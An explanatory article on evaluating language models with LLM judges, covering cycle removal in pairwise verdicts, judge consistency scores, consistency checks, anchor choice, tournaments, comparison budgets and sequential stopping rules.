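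Suppose five judges compare three answers. They prefer A to B by 4 votes to 1, B to C by 4 to 1, and C to A by 3 to 2, so the majority verdicts form a circular triad. The order A, B, C conflicts with 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 votes, and every other order conflicts with at least 7. PGED therefore deletes those five votes and ranks A first.

Checking every order becomes impractical with many answers, because ten answers have more than 3.6 million orders. PGED instead fills the list from both ends. An answer that no remaining answer beats goes in the next open place at the front, and an answer that beats no remaining answer goes in the next open place at the back. If there is neither, PGED puts the answer with the largest surplus of votes won over votes lost in the next open place at the front.

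Hu and colleagues tested the method by ranking 30 models with four judges. They measured the Spearman correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking and averaged it over five ways of combining results across questions.

| Judges | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.593 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.650 | 0.703 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.622 | 0.635 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.697 | 0.704 |
| All four merged | 0.707 | 0.725 |

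Merging the four judges raised the correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking by 0.01 over the best single judge, and removing cycles added another 0.02. These gains are small. AlpacaEval's ranking also comes from a language model judge, which uses one anchor, so a higher correlation may only mean that the four judges agree more with that judge.

A second experiment gives better evidence because its questions had checkable answers. Three small judges picked the best of ten answers that Qwen2 72B had written to each question. Removing cycles from their merged verdicts raised the share of correct picks from 74.3% to 76.6% on MATH, from 87.2% to 89.8% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, and from 69.3% to 71.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is about four more correct picks.

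Hu and colleagues also prove that PGED recovers the true order with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. The proof assumes that judges err independently and that each reverses a true preference less than half the time. If each judge is independently wrong on 30% of pairs, a majority vote of five judges is wrong on 16% and a vote of fifteen on 5%. Real judges are trained on similar data and often make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

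### Training judges on cleaned verdicts

Developers can also train a judge on verdicts that don't contradict one another. REPAIR, the method in *Aligning with Logic*, ranks the answers by each one's wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then replaces the original verdicts with ones that follow this ranking and adds verdicts for pairs that hadn't been compared.

The researchers tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries, after reversing 10% of them at random to imitate noise. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the noisy verdicts and another on the repaired ones. The copy trained on repaired verdicts was more consistent. Its verdicts contained no cycle in 95.4% of sets of five summaries, compared with 91.9% for the other copy, and it gave the same verdict whichever summary came first for 91.2% of pairs, compared with 88.4%. It was not more accurate, since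 it agreed with people 70.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the other copy.

The same study also claims that judges with fewer cycles produce better rankings when they sort texts with merge sort, but its evidence is thin. Phi-3-mini had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 Turbo and slightly lower agreement with people, but its ranking scored only slightly higher, at 0.339 against 0.335. Mistral 7B had fewer cycles than either, yet it agreed least with people and produced the worst ranking of the five judges, at 0.277. Across the five judges, ranking quality followed agreement with people much more closely than consistency.

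In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) discard contradictory verdicts instead of replacing them. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare pairs of answers from 14 models, with each pair shown in both orders. For each question, they looked for groups of answers in which a chain of preferences and ties led from every answer to every other. They ranked the answers in each group by number of wins and dropped the verdicts that conflicted with that ranking, about 20% of the total. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on the remaining verdicts and tested it on answers from seven other models.

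On average, 50.5% of the answers were in such a group when the judge had trained on the filtered verdicts, compared with 64.3% when it had trained on all the verdicts. Dropping a random 20% of verdicts made little difference, so the improvement came from which verdicts were removed rather than from the smaller training set. These percentages are much higher than those of Xu and colleagues because one contradiction can put every answer to a question into a group, as can ties.

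The smaller judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The large teacher model that supplied the verdicts agreed with people slightly more often, 68.9% of the time, although it was much less consistent than the smaller judge had become, with 68.0% of the answers it compared in contradictory groups.

### Weighting judges by reliability

Combining judges by simple averaging gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, avoid this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

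P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj) / σk))

The smaller a judge's σ, the more strongly it responds to differences in quality. If answer i scores 1 higher than answer j, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers i with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability 0.62. A computer estimates the answers' scores and each judge's σ together from the judges' stated probabilities, without human verdicts. This requires several judges, because with only one, doubling σ and all the scores would leave every prediction unchanged.

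On standard tests of summaries and other generated text, this method consistently produced better rankings than simple averaging. It also beat a method that used human labels to adjust the judges' probabilities. The judges it rated as reliable tended to have few circular triads, although the method does not count triads directly.

A small σ shows only that a judge's probabilities are decisive and fit the common ranking. If most of the judges on a panel confidently prefer longer answers, the common ranking will favour long answers. The method will then rate those judges as reliable and give less weight to a judge that evaluates the content.

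### Why a consistent bias survives

All these repairs use contradictions or disagreements as signs of error. If a judge always picks the longer answer, its verdicts never contradict each other, so PGED has nothing to remove, and the next judge trained on those verdicts learns the same bias.

Removing cycles can make a biased ranking worse. In the example with five judges, suppose A is the longest answer and C is the shortest and the only correct one. Most judges preferred A to B and B to C because of length, but when they compared C directly with A, three of the five noticed that C was right. Those three votes created the cycle. PGED deletes them because they conflict with the larger majorities, so C finishes last.

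Evaluators can still correct for a bias they already suspect, as Xu and colleagues did for length. Their correction put 17 or 18 more pairs of models in the same order as the human votes. This was about four times the gain from comparing every pair of models instead of comparing each model with a single anchor.

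## Scoring a model by the consistency of its own choices

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose estimating a judge's ability from the consistency of its verdicts. This relies on two assumptions: that a model that writes good answers can also recognize them, and that a good judge keeps picking the same winner when it compares the same two models on many questions. If both are true, an evaluator can rate a new model just by having it choose between stored answers.

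### The Consistency score

For each matchup, let p be the win rate that the judge gives one of the two models. The variance of a single win-or-loss outcome is then p(1 − p), which is 0 if the same model always wins and 0.25 if the wins split evenly. The Consistency score rescales the average of this variance over all matchups, giving more weight to matchups with more comparisons:

Consistency score = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

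Suppose a judge compares models A and B 20 times, and A gets 17 wins, 1 tie and 2 losses. Counting the tie as half a win, A's win rate p is 17.5 / 20 = 0.875, so p(1 − p) is about 0.109 and the score for this matchup is 0.56. A matchup scores 0 if the wins split 10 to 10 or if the judge calls every comparison a tie.

For a single matchup, the formula equals (2p − 1)², the square of the winner's lead. In the example, A's lead is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75, so the score is 0.75² = 0.56. Squaring makes small leads count for little, so a 12–8 split, which is a lead of 0.2, scores only 0.04.

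Tests that repeat a prompt or swap the answers measure consistency on the same pair of answers. The consistency score here covers a whole matchup between two models, which includes many different questions. A judge's score therefore falls if it prefers model A's poem and model B's proof, even though those choices don't contradict each other.

Chance also raises the score when there are few comparisons. A judge that picks at random will rarely split a matchup's 20 comparisons exactly 10 to 10, so its average score is 1/20 = 0.05 instead of 0. With 200 comparisons, the average is 0.005. Scores are therefore comparable only between judges that made the same number of comparisons per matchup.

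### The experiment with 24 judges

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 24 language models as judges. The judges' Elo ratings, based on human votes on Chatbot Arena, ranged from 1008 for Mistral 7B to 1315 for ChatGPT-4o. Each judge made 2,800 comparisons across 140 matchups, using answers that 35 models had written to questions from Chatbot Arena visitors. The researchers did not use the human votes that came with the answers.

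The list of matchups contains 70 pairs of models, so the 140 apparently count each pair twice, once for each answer order. Anyone who repeats the experiment needs to pool the two orders before calculating p. Otherwise, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score of 1 instead of 0.

The correlation between the judges' Consistency scores and their own Elo ratings was 0.91. A linear fit predicted each judge's Elo rating from its Consistency score with an average error of 35.2 points. Predicting the average rating for every judge would have given an average error of 78 points. The judges' Consistency ranks differed from their Elo ranks by 2.8 positions on average, while a random ranking of 24 models would be off by about 8.

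The scores were low, from 0.093 to 0.257. A score of 0.257 corresponds to a typical win rate of about 75% for the favoured model, and 0.093 to about 65%.

The score's correlation with Elo is weaker within groups of similar models. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed that the judges formed three clusters, and the correlation was 0.74 in the weakest, 0.76 in the middle one and only 0.12 in the strongest. The ten judges in the strongest cluster have the highest Elo ratings and all scored at least 0.203, while none of the other 14 scored above 0.167. This gap explains much of the overall correlation. A score that showed only whether a judge belonged to the top ten would have a correlation of 0.86 with Elo.

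Within the top ten, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical Consistency scores (0.222 and 0.223), although their Elo ratings were 65 points apart. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest Consistency score but only the sixth-highest Elo rating. Ten models are too few to measure the correlation precisely, so it could be well above 0.12. Still, the researchers say the score's main limitation is that it cannot distinguish top models, and they suggest using it for smaller models.

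### Unequal matchups separate the judges

Matchups between models of very different quality provide much more information about the judges than close matchups do. In the experiment, Elo differences between the two answering models ranged from 307 points, for an early GPT-4 against ChatGLM-6B, to 7 points, for Claude 2.1 against Claude Instant. Judges' results varied most on the matchups with large differences. If one model is far better, a good judge picks its answers nearly every time, while a poor judge picks them less consistently. Even an excellent judge splits its verdicts when the two models are about equally good, so its results look the same as those of a judge that guesses.

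Ramaswamy and colleagues then recalculated the scores from fewer matchups, starting with the most unequal. The 10 most unequal matchups gave a correlation of 0.88 with Elo, and 30 gave 0.91, the same as all 140. The closer matchups lowered every judge's score but didn't weaken the correlation.

Using the most unequal matchups makes the test short, but the researchers chose them using Elo ratings from human votes, so the claim that the method needs no human data needs qualifying. An evaluator could instead pair models that obviously differ in strength, and would need to do so only once, because every new judge can compare the same stored answers.

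### Why the score fails at the top

Suppose model A has the better answer on a share q of the questions, and a judge picks the worse answer at random on a share e of them. The judge's errors shrink A's lead from 2q − 1 to (2q − 1)(1 − 2e). The score for the matchup, apart from chance variation, is therefore

(2q − 1)² × (1 − 2e)²

The first factor depends only on the models that wrote the answers, so it is the same for every judge. The second depends on the judge's error rate. It is 0.09 for a judge that errs on 35% of pairs and 0.81 for one that errs on 5%, a difference that is easy to detect. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 3% raises it only from 0.81 to 0.88.

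The scores of the ten strongest judges had a standard deviation of 0.015. If verdicts were independent, the standard error of a score based on 2,800 comparisons would be about 0.016, so chance can hide differences this small. The judges all compared the same answers, which removes some of the chance variation from the differences between their scores, but probably not all of it.

More comparisons would reduce chance variation but not systematic errors. If A has the better answer on 60% of questions and B on 40%, a perfect judge scores (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. A judge can score higher only by being wrong on some questions. If A always writes the longer answer, a judge that always picks the longer answer gets the maximum score of 1.

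A high score is therefore good evidence of ability only if judges differ mainly in how many random errors they make. That is plausible when the judges range from Mistral 7B to ChatGPT-4o. Strong judges make few random errors, so their scores depend more on the criteria they apply. A judge that favours polished or long answers will pick the same model on nearly every question, while one that checks each answer for mistakes will split its verdicts more evenly.

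The experiment's Elo ratings give a rough estimate of how a judge would score if it picked each model exactly as often as the ratings predict human voters would. On the 70 pairs of models, its score would be about 0.08, and chance variation would raise it to between 0.10 and 0.13. Gemma 7B scored 0.111 and Mistral 7B 0.123, so this judge would rank among the weakest. The ten strongest judges scored about twice as high. This doesn't prove that they were biased, because one judge with fixed criteria should be more regular than thousands of voters with different tastes. But it shows that a judge can get a higher Consistency score by moving further from the human votes.

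### Other evidence on consistency and ability

Other measures of consistency also follow ability closely when the judges differ widely. Order-flip rates in SAGE, for example, had correlations of 0.80 and above with error rates on labelled tests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy on LLMBar and the order-flip rate was −0.957. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs and flipped on 32.0%, while the MiniMax models flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. Despite the strong correlation across all eight judges, none of the nine tests comparing each MiniMax release with the next, on three sets of answer pairs, found a significant difference in accuracy.

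Oesterheld tested one model at a time under randomly generated prompts and temperatures, which removed most of the differences in general ability. The correlation between inconsistency and judging error was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano, across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature, and 0.03 for Claude 3 Haiku, across 105. The combinations that made these models more consistent were therefore only slightly more likely, if at all, to make them better judges.

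A judge can also be consistent because it overlooks changes that should affect its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well judges ignore changes that shouldn't affect a verdict and how well they respond to changes that should. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first measure scored only 0.319 on the second. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found a similar gap between consistency and correctness in judges' written reasons. When a verdict disagreed with the human label, the judge's reasons still supported that verdict 65.8% of the time.

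### Scoring judges against a stronger model

An evaluator can avoid rewarding a judge merely for being consistent by comparing its verdicts with those of a stronger model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, first tested whether models that write better answers are also better judges. They ranked 15 models on both abilities. To rank them as writers, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. To rank them as judges, each model judged pairs of answers and was scored by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between its verdicts and GPT-4o's.

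The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.839 on AlpacaEval's questions and 0.971 on Arena-Hard's, after the researchers dropped every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. This filter removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of those from Arena-Hard. Without it, the correlations were 0.743 and 0.793. Using weaker models than GPT-4o as the authority generally gave lower correlations.

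The team then built AlignEval, a benchmark of 2,671 pairs of answers with stored verdicts from GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new model takes the test by judging these pairs, so nobody has to evaluate answers the model writes itself. The table gives the Spearman correlations between several benchmarks' rankings of 23 models and Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The last column averages each benchmark's ranking with the ranking from IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether a model follows precise instructions.

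| Benchmark | Alone | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 | – |
| GPT-4o judging the models' answers | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude's verdicts | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| Judging pairs with human labels | 0.813 | 0.904 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.891 |

AlignEval did nearly as well as Arena-Hard, although it never uses the tested models' answers. It did worse than IFEval, but combining the two raised the correlation from IFEval's 0.919 to 0.946, so the models' judgments contained some information that IFEval did not measure.

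Individual models can still be much better at one task than the other. Llama 3 8B had the lowest AlignEval score of the 23 models but ranked above five of them on Chatbot Arena. A judge's rank also depends on the type of question. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was the fifth-best of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and second from last on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness.

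Comparing a judge with a stronger model also builds the stronger model's preferences into the score. AlignEval ranked an earlier version of GPT-4o second when it used GPT-4o's verdicts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first when it used Claude's. Agreement among judges is weak evidence of agreement with people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study of twelve judges in which the human voter agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time when all twelve chose the same answer.

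Liu, Liu and Cohan point out that a developer could also raise a model's AlignEval score by training it to judge, without improving its own answers. The Consistency score has the same weakness, because a model could learn to recognize which model wrote each answer and always favour the same model's answers, without reading the question.

*PiCO* (2024), an earlier method, needs no stronger model. Models answer unlabelled questions and judge one another's answers, with five randomly chosen judges for each pair of answers. The method then looks for weights under which the models whose verdicts count most also have the best-scoring answers. The method assumes that good answerers are good judges, so it can't test whether they are.

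### When an inconsistency proves an error

A stricter way to use consistency is to look for outputs that can't all be correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr propose this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for models whose individual decisions people can't verify. The evaluator needs a rule that connects the correct outputs for related inputs. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster that gives a team a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't identify which.

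Consistency can also be tested in chess, where models already play better than people. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The chess program Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When the researchers rotated or mirrored 200,000 random positions without pawns, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after its own recommended move.

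Large errors were rare, but an algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to make Leela's ratings disagree found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also checked forecasts by GPT-4. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1, and GPT-4 missed this by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions. They then told the model to write down the opposite question and answer both together. This cut the failures to 2.9% but didn't make the model more consistent in general, as the rate at which it gave very different answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

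In a third test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant defendants bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse criminal record. A model that denied bail to everyone would never be inconsistent in this way, so the absence of violations doesn't show that a model's decisions are right.

If the answers differ in quality, an order flip or a circular triad proves that at least one pairwise verdict is wrong. A 12–8 split across 20 different questions doesn't prove an error, because each model may have written the better answer on the questions it won. Such a split still lowers the judge's Consistency score, even though the verdicts don't contradict each other.

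A follow-up study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), applied ten checks to a range of forecasters and compared the violations with the forecasters' errors once the outcomes were known. Even real contradictions did not always indicate lower ability. Their correlations with error ranged from −0.36 to 0.92, depending on the check, the measure of inconsistency and the set of questions. One of the best checks compares the forecast that two events will both happen with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Its correlation with forecasting error was between 0.69 and 0.92. The simpler check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 had correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 on questions from prediction markets, but −0.36 and −0.13 on questions based on news articles.

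Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities to make them contradict one another less. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others. Its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate either. A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% passes several of the checks perfectly.

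## How many comparisons are needed and what they cost

The cost of a ranking can include writing golden answers, running the evaluated models on the questions, and using a language model either to mark each answer or to compare the answers in pairs. An evaluator pays for golden answers once and can reuse them for every later model, but each new model needs new comparisons.

### A budget for 12 models and 492 questions

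In Remeli and Hardt's experiment on MMLU-Pro, 12 models each answered 492 questions. Marking the 5,904 answers against golden answers takes one language model call per answer. Comparing every pair of models on every question takes 32,472 calls. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it takes 64,944 calls, 11 times as many as marking.

Each comparison also costs more than marking one answer, because the judge has to read two answers. Suppose a question has 150 tokens, the instructions 100, a candidate answer 500 and a golden answer 50, and the marker or judge writes 100 tokens. The marker then reads 800 tokens per answer, while the judge reads 1,250 to compare two answers without the golden answer.

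Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written in late 2026. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. The companies' cheapest current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At the mid-range price, a comparison that reads 1,250 tokens and writes 100 costs $0.0035, and a mark costs $0.0026. The table gives the totals, assuming the models that write answers all have the same prices as the judge.

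| Step | Calls | Mid-range model | Cheapest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 5,904 | $31 | $1.56 |
| Marking against golden answers | 5,904 | $15 | $0.77 |
| Direct judging | 5,904 | $15 | $0.74 |
| One anchor, both orders | 10,824 | $38 | $1.89 |
| Every pair, one order | 32,472 | $114 | $5.68 |
| Every pair, both orders | 64,944 | $227 | $11.37 |

Anthropic halves these prices for calls that can wait and run as a batch, which suits comparisons of stored answers. With the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge, comparing every pair in both orders would cost $909 without the batch discount.

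Reasoning can change the budget more than the layout does. If the mid-range judge writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the last row rises from $227 to about $1,526. Marking seldom needs reasoning, since even a very small model matched answers to golden answers almost perfectly in Chandak and colleagues' test. If the models under evaluation also reason, and each writes 5,000 extra tokens per question, generating the answers costs about $326, more than all the comparisons by a judge that doesn't reason.

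A public benchmark such as MMLU-Pro comes with golden answers, so marking models against them is cheaper than pairwise comparison from the first evaluation. If an expert charges $5 per golden answer for new questions, a key for 492 questions costs $2,460. Marking 12 models with the key costs $212 less than comparing every pair in both orders, so the key pays for itself after 12 such evaluations, each with 12 new models.

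If the new models all join one leaderboard, the key pays off sooner, because every newcomer has to face all the earlier models. With m models, the two totals are

pairs: 492 × m(m − 1) × $0.0035

golden answers: $2,460 + 492 × m × $0.0026

Comparing pairs becomes the more expensive option at 39 models, or at 170 with the cheapest judge. With a single anchor and the mid-range judge, the threshold is more than 1,100 models. At these prices, saving on judge calls is rarely a good enough reason to write golden answers. A better reason is that marks usually give the evaluator more information than verdicts.

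### How many questions it takes to separate two models

Suppose only model A is right on 18% of questions, only model B is right on 12%, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 70%. A is therefore 6 percentage points more accurate, and the evaluator wants enough questions to detect this difference.

The usual requirements are a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. If A were no better than B, the test would wrongly favour A at most 5% of the time, and if A really has the assumed lead, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For a series of wins and losses in which A wins a share p, the number needed is approximately

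n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and 0.842 from the 80% power.

With golden answers, only the questions that exactly one model gets right matter. A wins 18 out of every 30 of these, so p = 0.6 and n = 153. These make up 30% of all questions, so the evaluator needs 153 / 0.30 = 510 questions.

Now suppose that a judge picks the right answer on 85% of discriminative pairs and guesses on the rest. A's win rate has three parts:

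- A alone is right and the judge picks A: 0.18 × 0.85 = 0.153
- B alone is right and the judge wrongly picks A: 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.018
- neither answer is better and the judge guesses A: 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350

The total is 0.521. With p = 0.521, the formula gives about 3,500 questions, almost seven times as many as with golden answers.

Most of the increase comes from guessing on pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. A judge that guessed on these pairs but was always right on the discriminative ones would give A a win rate of 53% and need about 1,700 questions. A 15% error rate on the discriminative pairs doubles that number. If the judge made the same errors but declared ties instead of guessing, it would need about 1,050 questions.

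The gap also shrinks if the judge tends to favor the more accurate model on pairs where neither answer is better, as it did in Remeli and Hardt's experiments. If A wins 52% of those pairs instead of 50%, its overall win rate is 53.5% and the evaluator needs only about 1,260 questions. At 55%, the number falls to about 490, slightly fewer than with golden answers. But if the judge prefers B's style and picks B on 53% of those pairs, A's overall win rate is exactly 50%, and no number of comparisons will show that A is more accurate.

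The figure of 3,500 questions is for two models judged only against each other. In a ranking of 12 models, A and B are also each compared with the other ten, and a Bradley–Terry fit uses those results too. If all the verdicts were independent and the models were close in strength, this would reduce the number of questions needed by a factor of six, to just under 600. The real reduction is smaller because each answer appears in 11 comparisons, so one bad answer can lose all of them.

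Comparing the two models by pairwise judging takes 3,500 questions to reach the certainty that 510 questions with golden answers provide. At the mid-range price, generating answers to the 3,500 questions and judging each pair once costs $49. Generating and marking answers to the 510 questions costs $8, plus the golden answers, so that method is cheaper only if a golden answer costs less than about 8 cents. If an evaluator can find 3,500 suitable questions and trusts the judge's errors to be random, pairwise judging is much cheaper, though each question is less informative.

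The opposite holds when answers are expensive to produce. If each answer comes from a long task that costs $5 to run, the additional 2,990 questions cost almost $30,000, and it would be worth paying up to about $58 for each golden answer.

### Why a mid-ranked anchor works best

An anchor reduces the number of comparisons but makes many of them uninformative. To measure how much this matters, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then used these verdicts to work out the ranking each model would have produced as the anchor, and compared it with the ranking from all pairs.

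With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the ranking. The ranking it produced had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the full ranking, so 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the opposite order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the opposite order. Anchors near the bottom also did badly. The pattern was the same with the other judges and on AlpacaEval's questions.

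The reason is easy to see from o3's results. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Those verdicts are uninformative, because they don't help to put the other 21 models in order. Suppose the judge only declares wins and losses, and a share k of the models beat the anchor on a prompt. The share of pairs of models that the prompt can separate is then about

2k(1 − k)

This is 50% if half the models beat the anchor and 18% if only a tenth do. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a judge with a five-point scale, which can also separate a narrow win from a clear one. Even so, only 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

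They then used the test from the example above to calculate how many prompts an anchor layout needs. The win rate in the table is the share of prompts that one model won, out of those on which the two models got different verdicts.

| Win rate | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
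| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard 2.0 has only 750 prompts, too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably with any of the 22 anchors. When 54% of prompts are informative, a test that also uses the size of each win needs 930 prompts instead of 1,143, which is still too many. The shortfall affects only very close models, because by the same formula 750 prompts are enough to detect a win rate of about 56% with the best anchor and 57% with the worst.

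The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking, based on Chatbot Arena votes, by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. With every pair compared, the best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.18. Even the best judge reached a tau of only 0.514 with the human ranking, so a ranking can closely match the one from all pairs and still be far from the human one.

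More prompts improved the rankings from most anchors. With about 600 prompts, the average anchor's ranking agreed with the human votes nearly as well as the ranking from all pairs did. The ranking with o3 as the anchor agreed much less well, no matter how many prompts the researchers used.

An evaluator doesn't know in advance which model will rank in the middle, but a small trial can help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked ten prompts and at least eight models at random and calculated how informative each possible anchor was. These estimates correlated above 0.91 with those from the full data. They also point out that the middle depends on which models are in the ranking, so an evaluator who wants to separate the strongest models needs a strong anchor. With three models or fewer, an outside anchor is unnecessary because comparing every pair takes no more comparisons.

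### Tournaments compared with an anchor

Son and colleagues designed Arena-Lite to rank models through knockout tournaments instead of comparing each one with an anchor model. They tested it on 19 leading models from 2024, using the 500 prompts of the original Arena-Hard. For the anchor-based ranking, the judge compared each model with GPT-4-0314, the benchmark's usual anchor. The table shows the median Spearman correlation between each ranking and Chatbot Arena's over 500 trials.

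| Judge | Prompts | One anchor | Tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 0.895 | 0.901 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 500 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 500 | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 500 | 0.089 | −0.124 |

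Tournaments usually did better than the anchor, but the gain was tiny with strong judges, and the anchor did slightly better with GPT-4o on 250 prompts. The largest gains came with judges of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tournaments did worse with the two smallest judges, possibly because a poor judge advances wrong answers to later rounds, although judges this weak are of little use in any layout.

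With 19 models, tournaments need only about 5% fewer comparisons than an outside anchor does. The anchor that Son and colleagues compared tournaments against, GPT-4-0314, dates from early 2023 and was probably weaker than most of the 19 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an anchor that weak. A mid-ranked anchor might have closed much of the gap between the two methods.

Tournaments are less convenient for adding a model to a finished leaderboard. Son and colleagues tried to place a new model by a kind of binary search, comparing it first with a model near the middle of the ranking and then with one higher or lower, depending on the result. This was less reliable than comparing the new model's answers with those of the top-ranked model.

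### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

All these layouts fix the number of comparisons in advance, which wastes money on matchups that are already clear. Checking the results along the way and stopping at the first significant difference is invalid, because an ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and with enough checks a false alarm becomes very likely.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, a Google Research paper from November, use a rule that allows the evaluator to look after every verdict. It works like a series of bets, and in its simplest form it has four steps:

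1. Give each of the two models a total of 1.
2. Draw a question at random and get a verdict on the two models' answers.
3. Multiply the winner's total by 1.2 and the loser's by 0.8.
4. If either total has reached 20, stop and declare that model better. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If A wins 90 of the first 150 comparisons, its total is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5, so the evaluator can stop. If A wins every time, 17 comparisons are enough.

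The rule keeps the error rate to at most 5% because a model's total doesn't grow on average unless the model is better. If A and B are equally good, A's total is as likely to be multiplied by 1.2 as by 0.8, and the average of the two is 1. A total that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the evaluator continues. For an error rate of 1%, the threshold is 100.

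The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are twice 0.6 and twice 0.4, so they are a bet that the better model wins 60% of the time. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues adjust the bet as verdicts come in. If the bet matches the true win rate, the evaluator needs about 23 comparisons for a win rate of 75%, 149 for 60% and 3,700 for 52%. An evaluator who compares 12 models will therefore finish most matchups quickly and use nearly all the comparisons on the close ones.

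The 5% error rate applies to a single matchup. Sorting 12 models by merge sort takes up to 33 matchups, so the final order could easily contain a mistake. Keeping the total risk at 5% would require raising the threshold from 20 to 660, which roughly doubles the number of verdicts needed.

### Choosing the pairs and the questions

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues combine this stopping rule with a sorting method, either merge sort or quicksort. The sorting method determines which two models to compare next, and the stopping rule determines when to stop comparing them. The researchers also allow a higher risk of error on close matchups than on clear ones. Close matchups take many verdicts to settle, and an error does little harm when people are nearly evenly divided about the two models.

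The method also chooses the questions. Before each verdict, Gemini 3.6 Flash reads the available questions and the earlier results, and predicts which of the two models people would prefer on each question. The method then picks questions with a clear predicted preference more often. To keep this from distorting the result, it multiplies both totals by the question's normal chance of selection divided by its actual chance. For example, if a question was twice as likely as normal to be picked, both totals are halved. Bad predictions therefore waste verdicts but don't raise the error rate.

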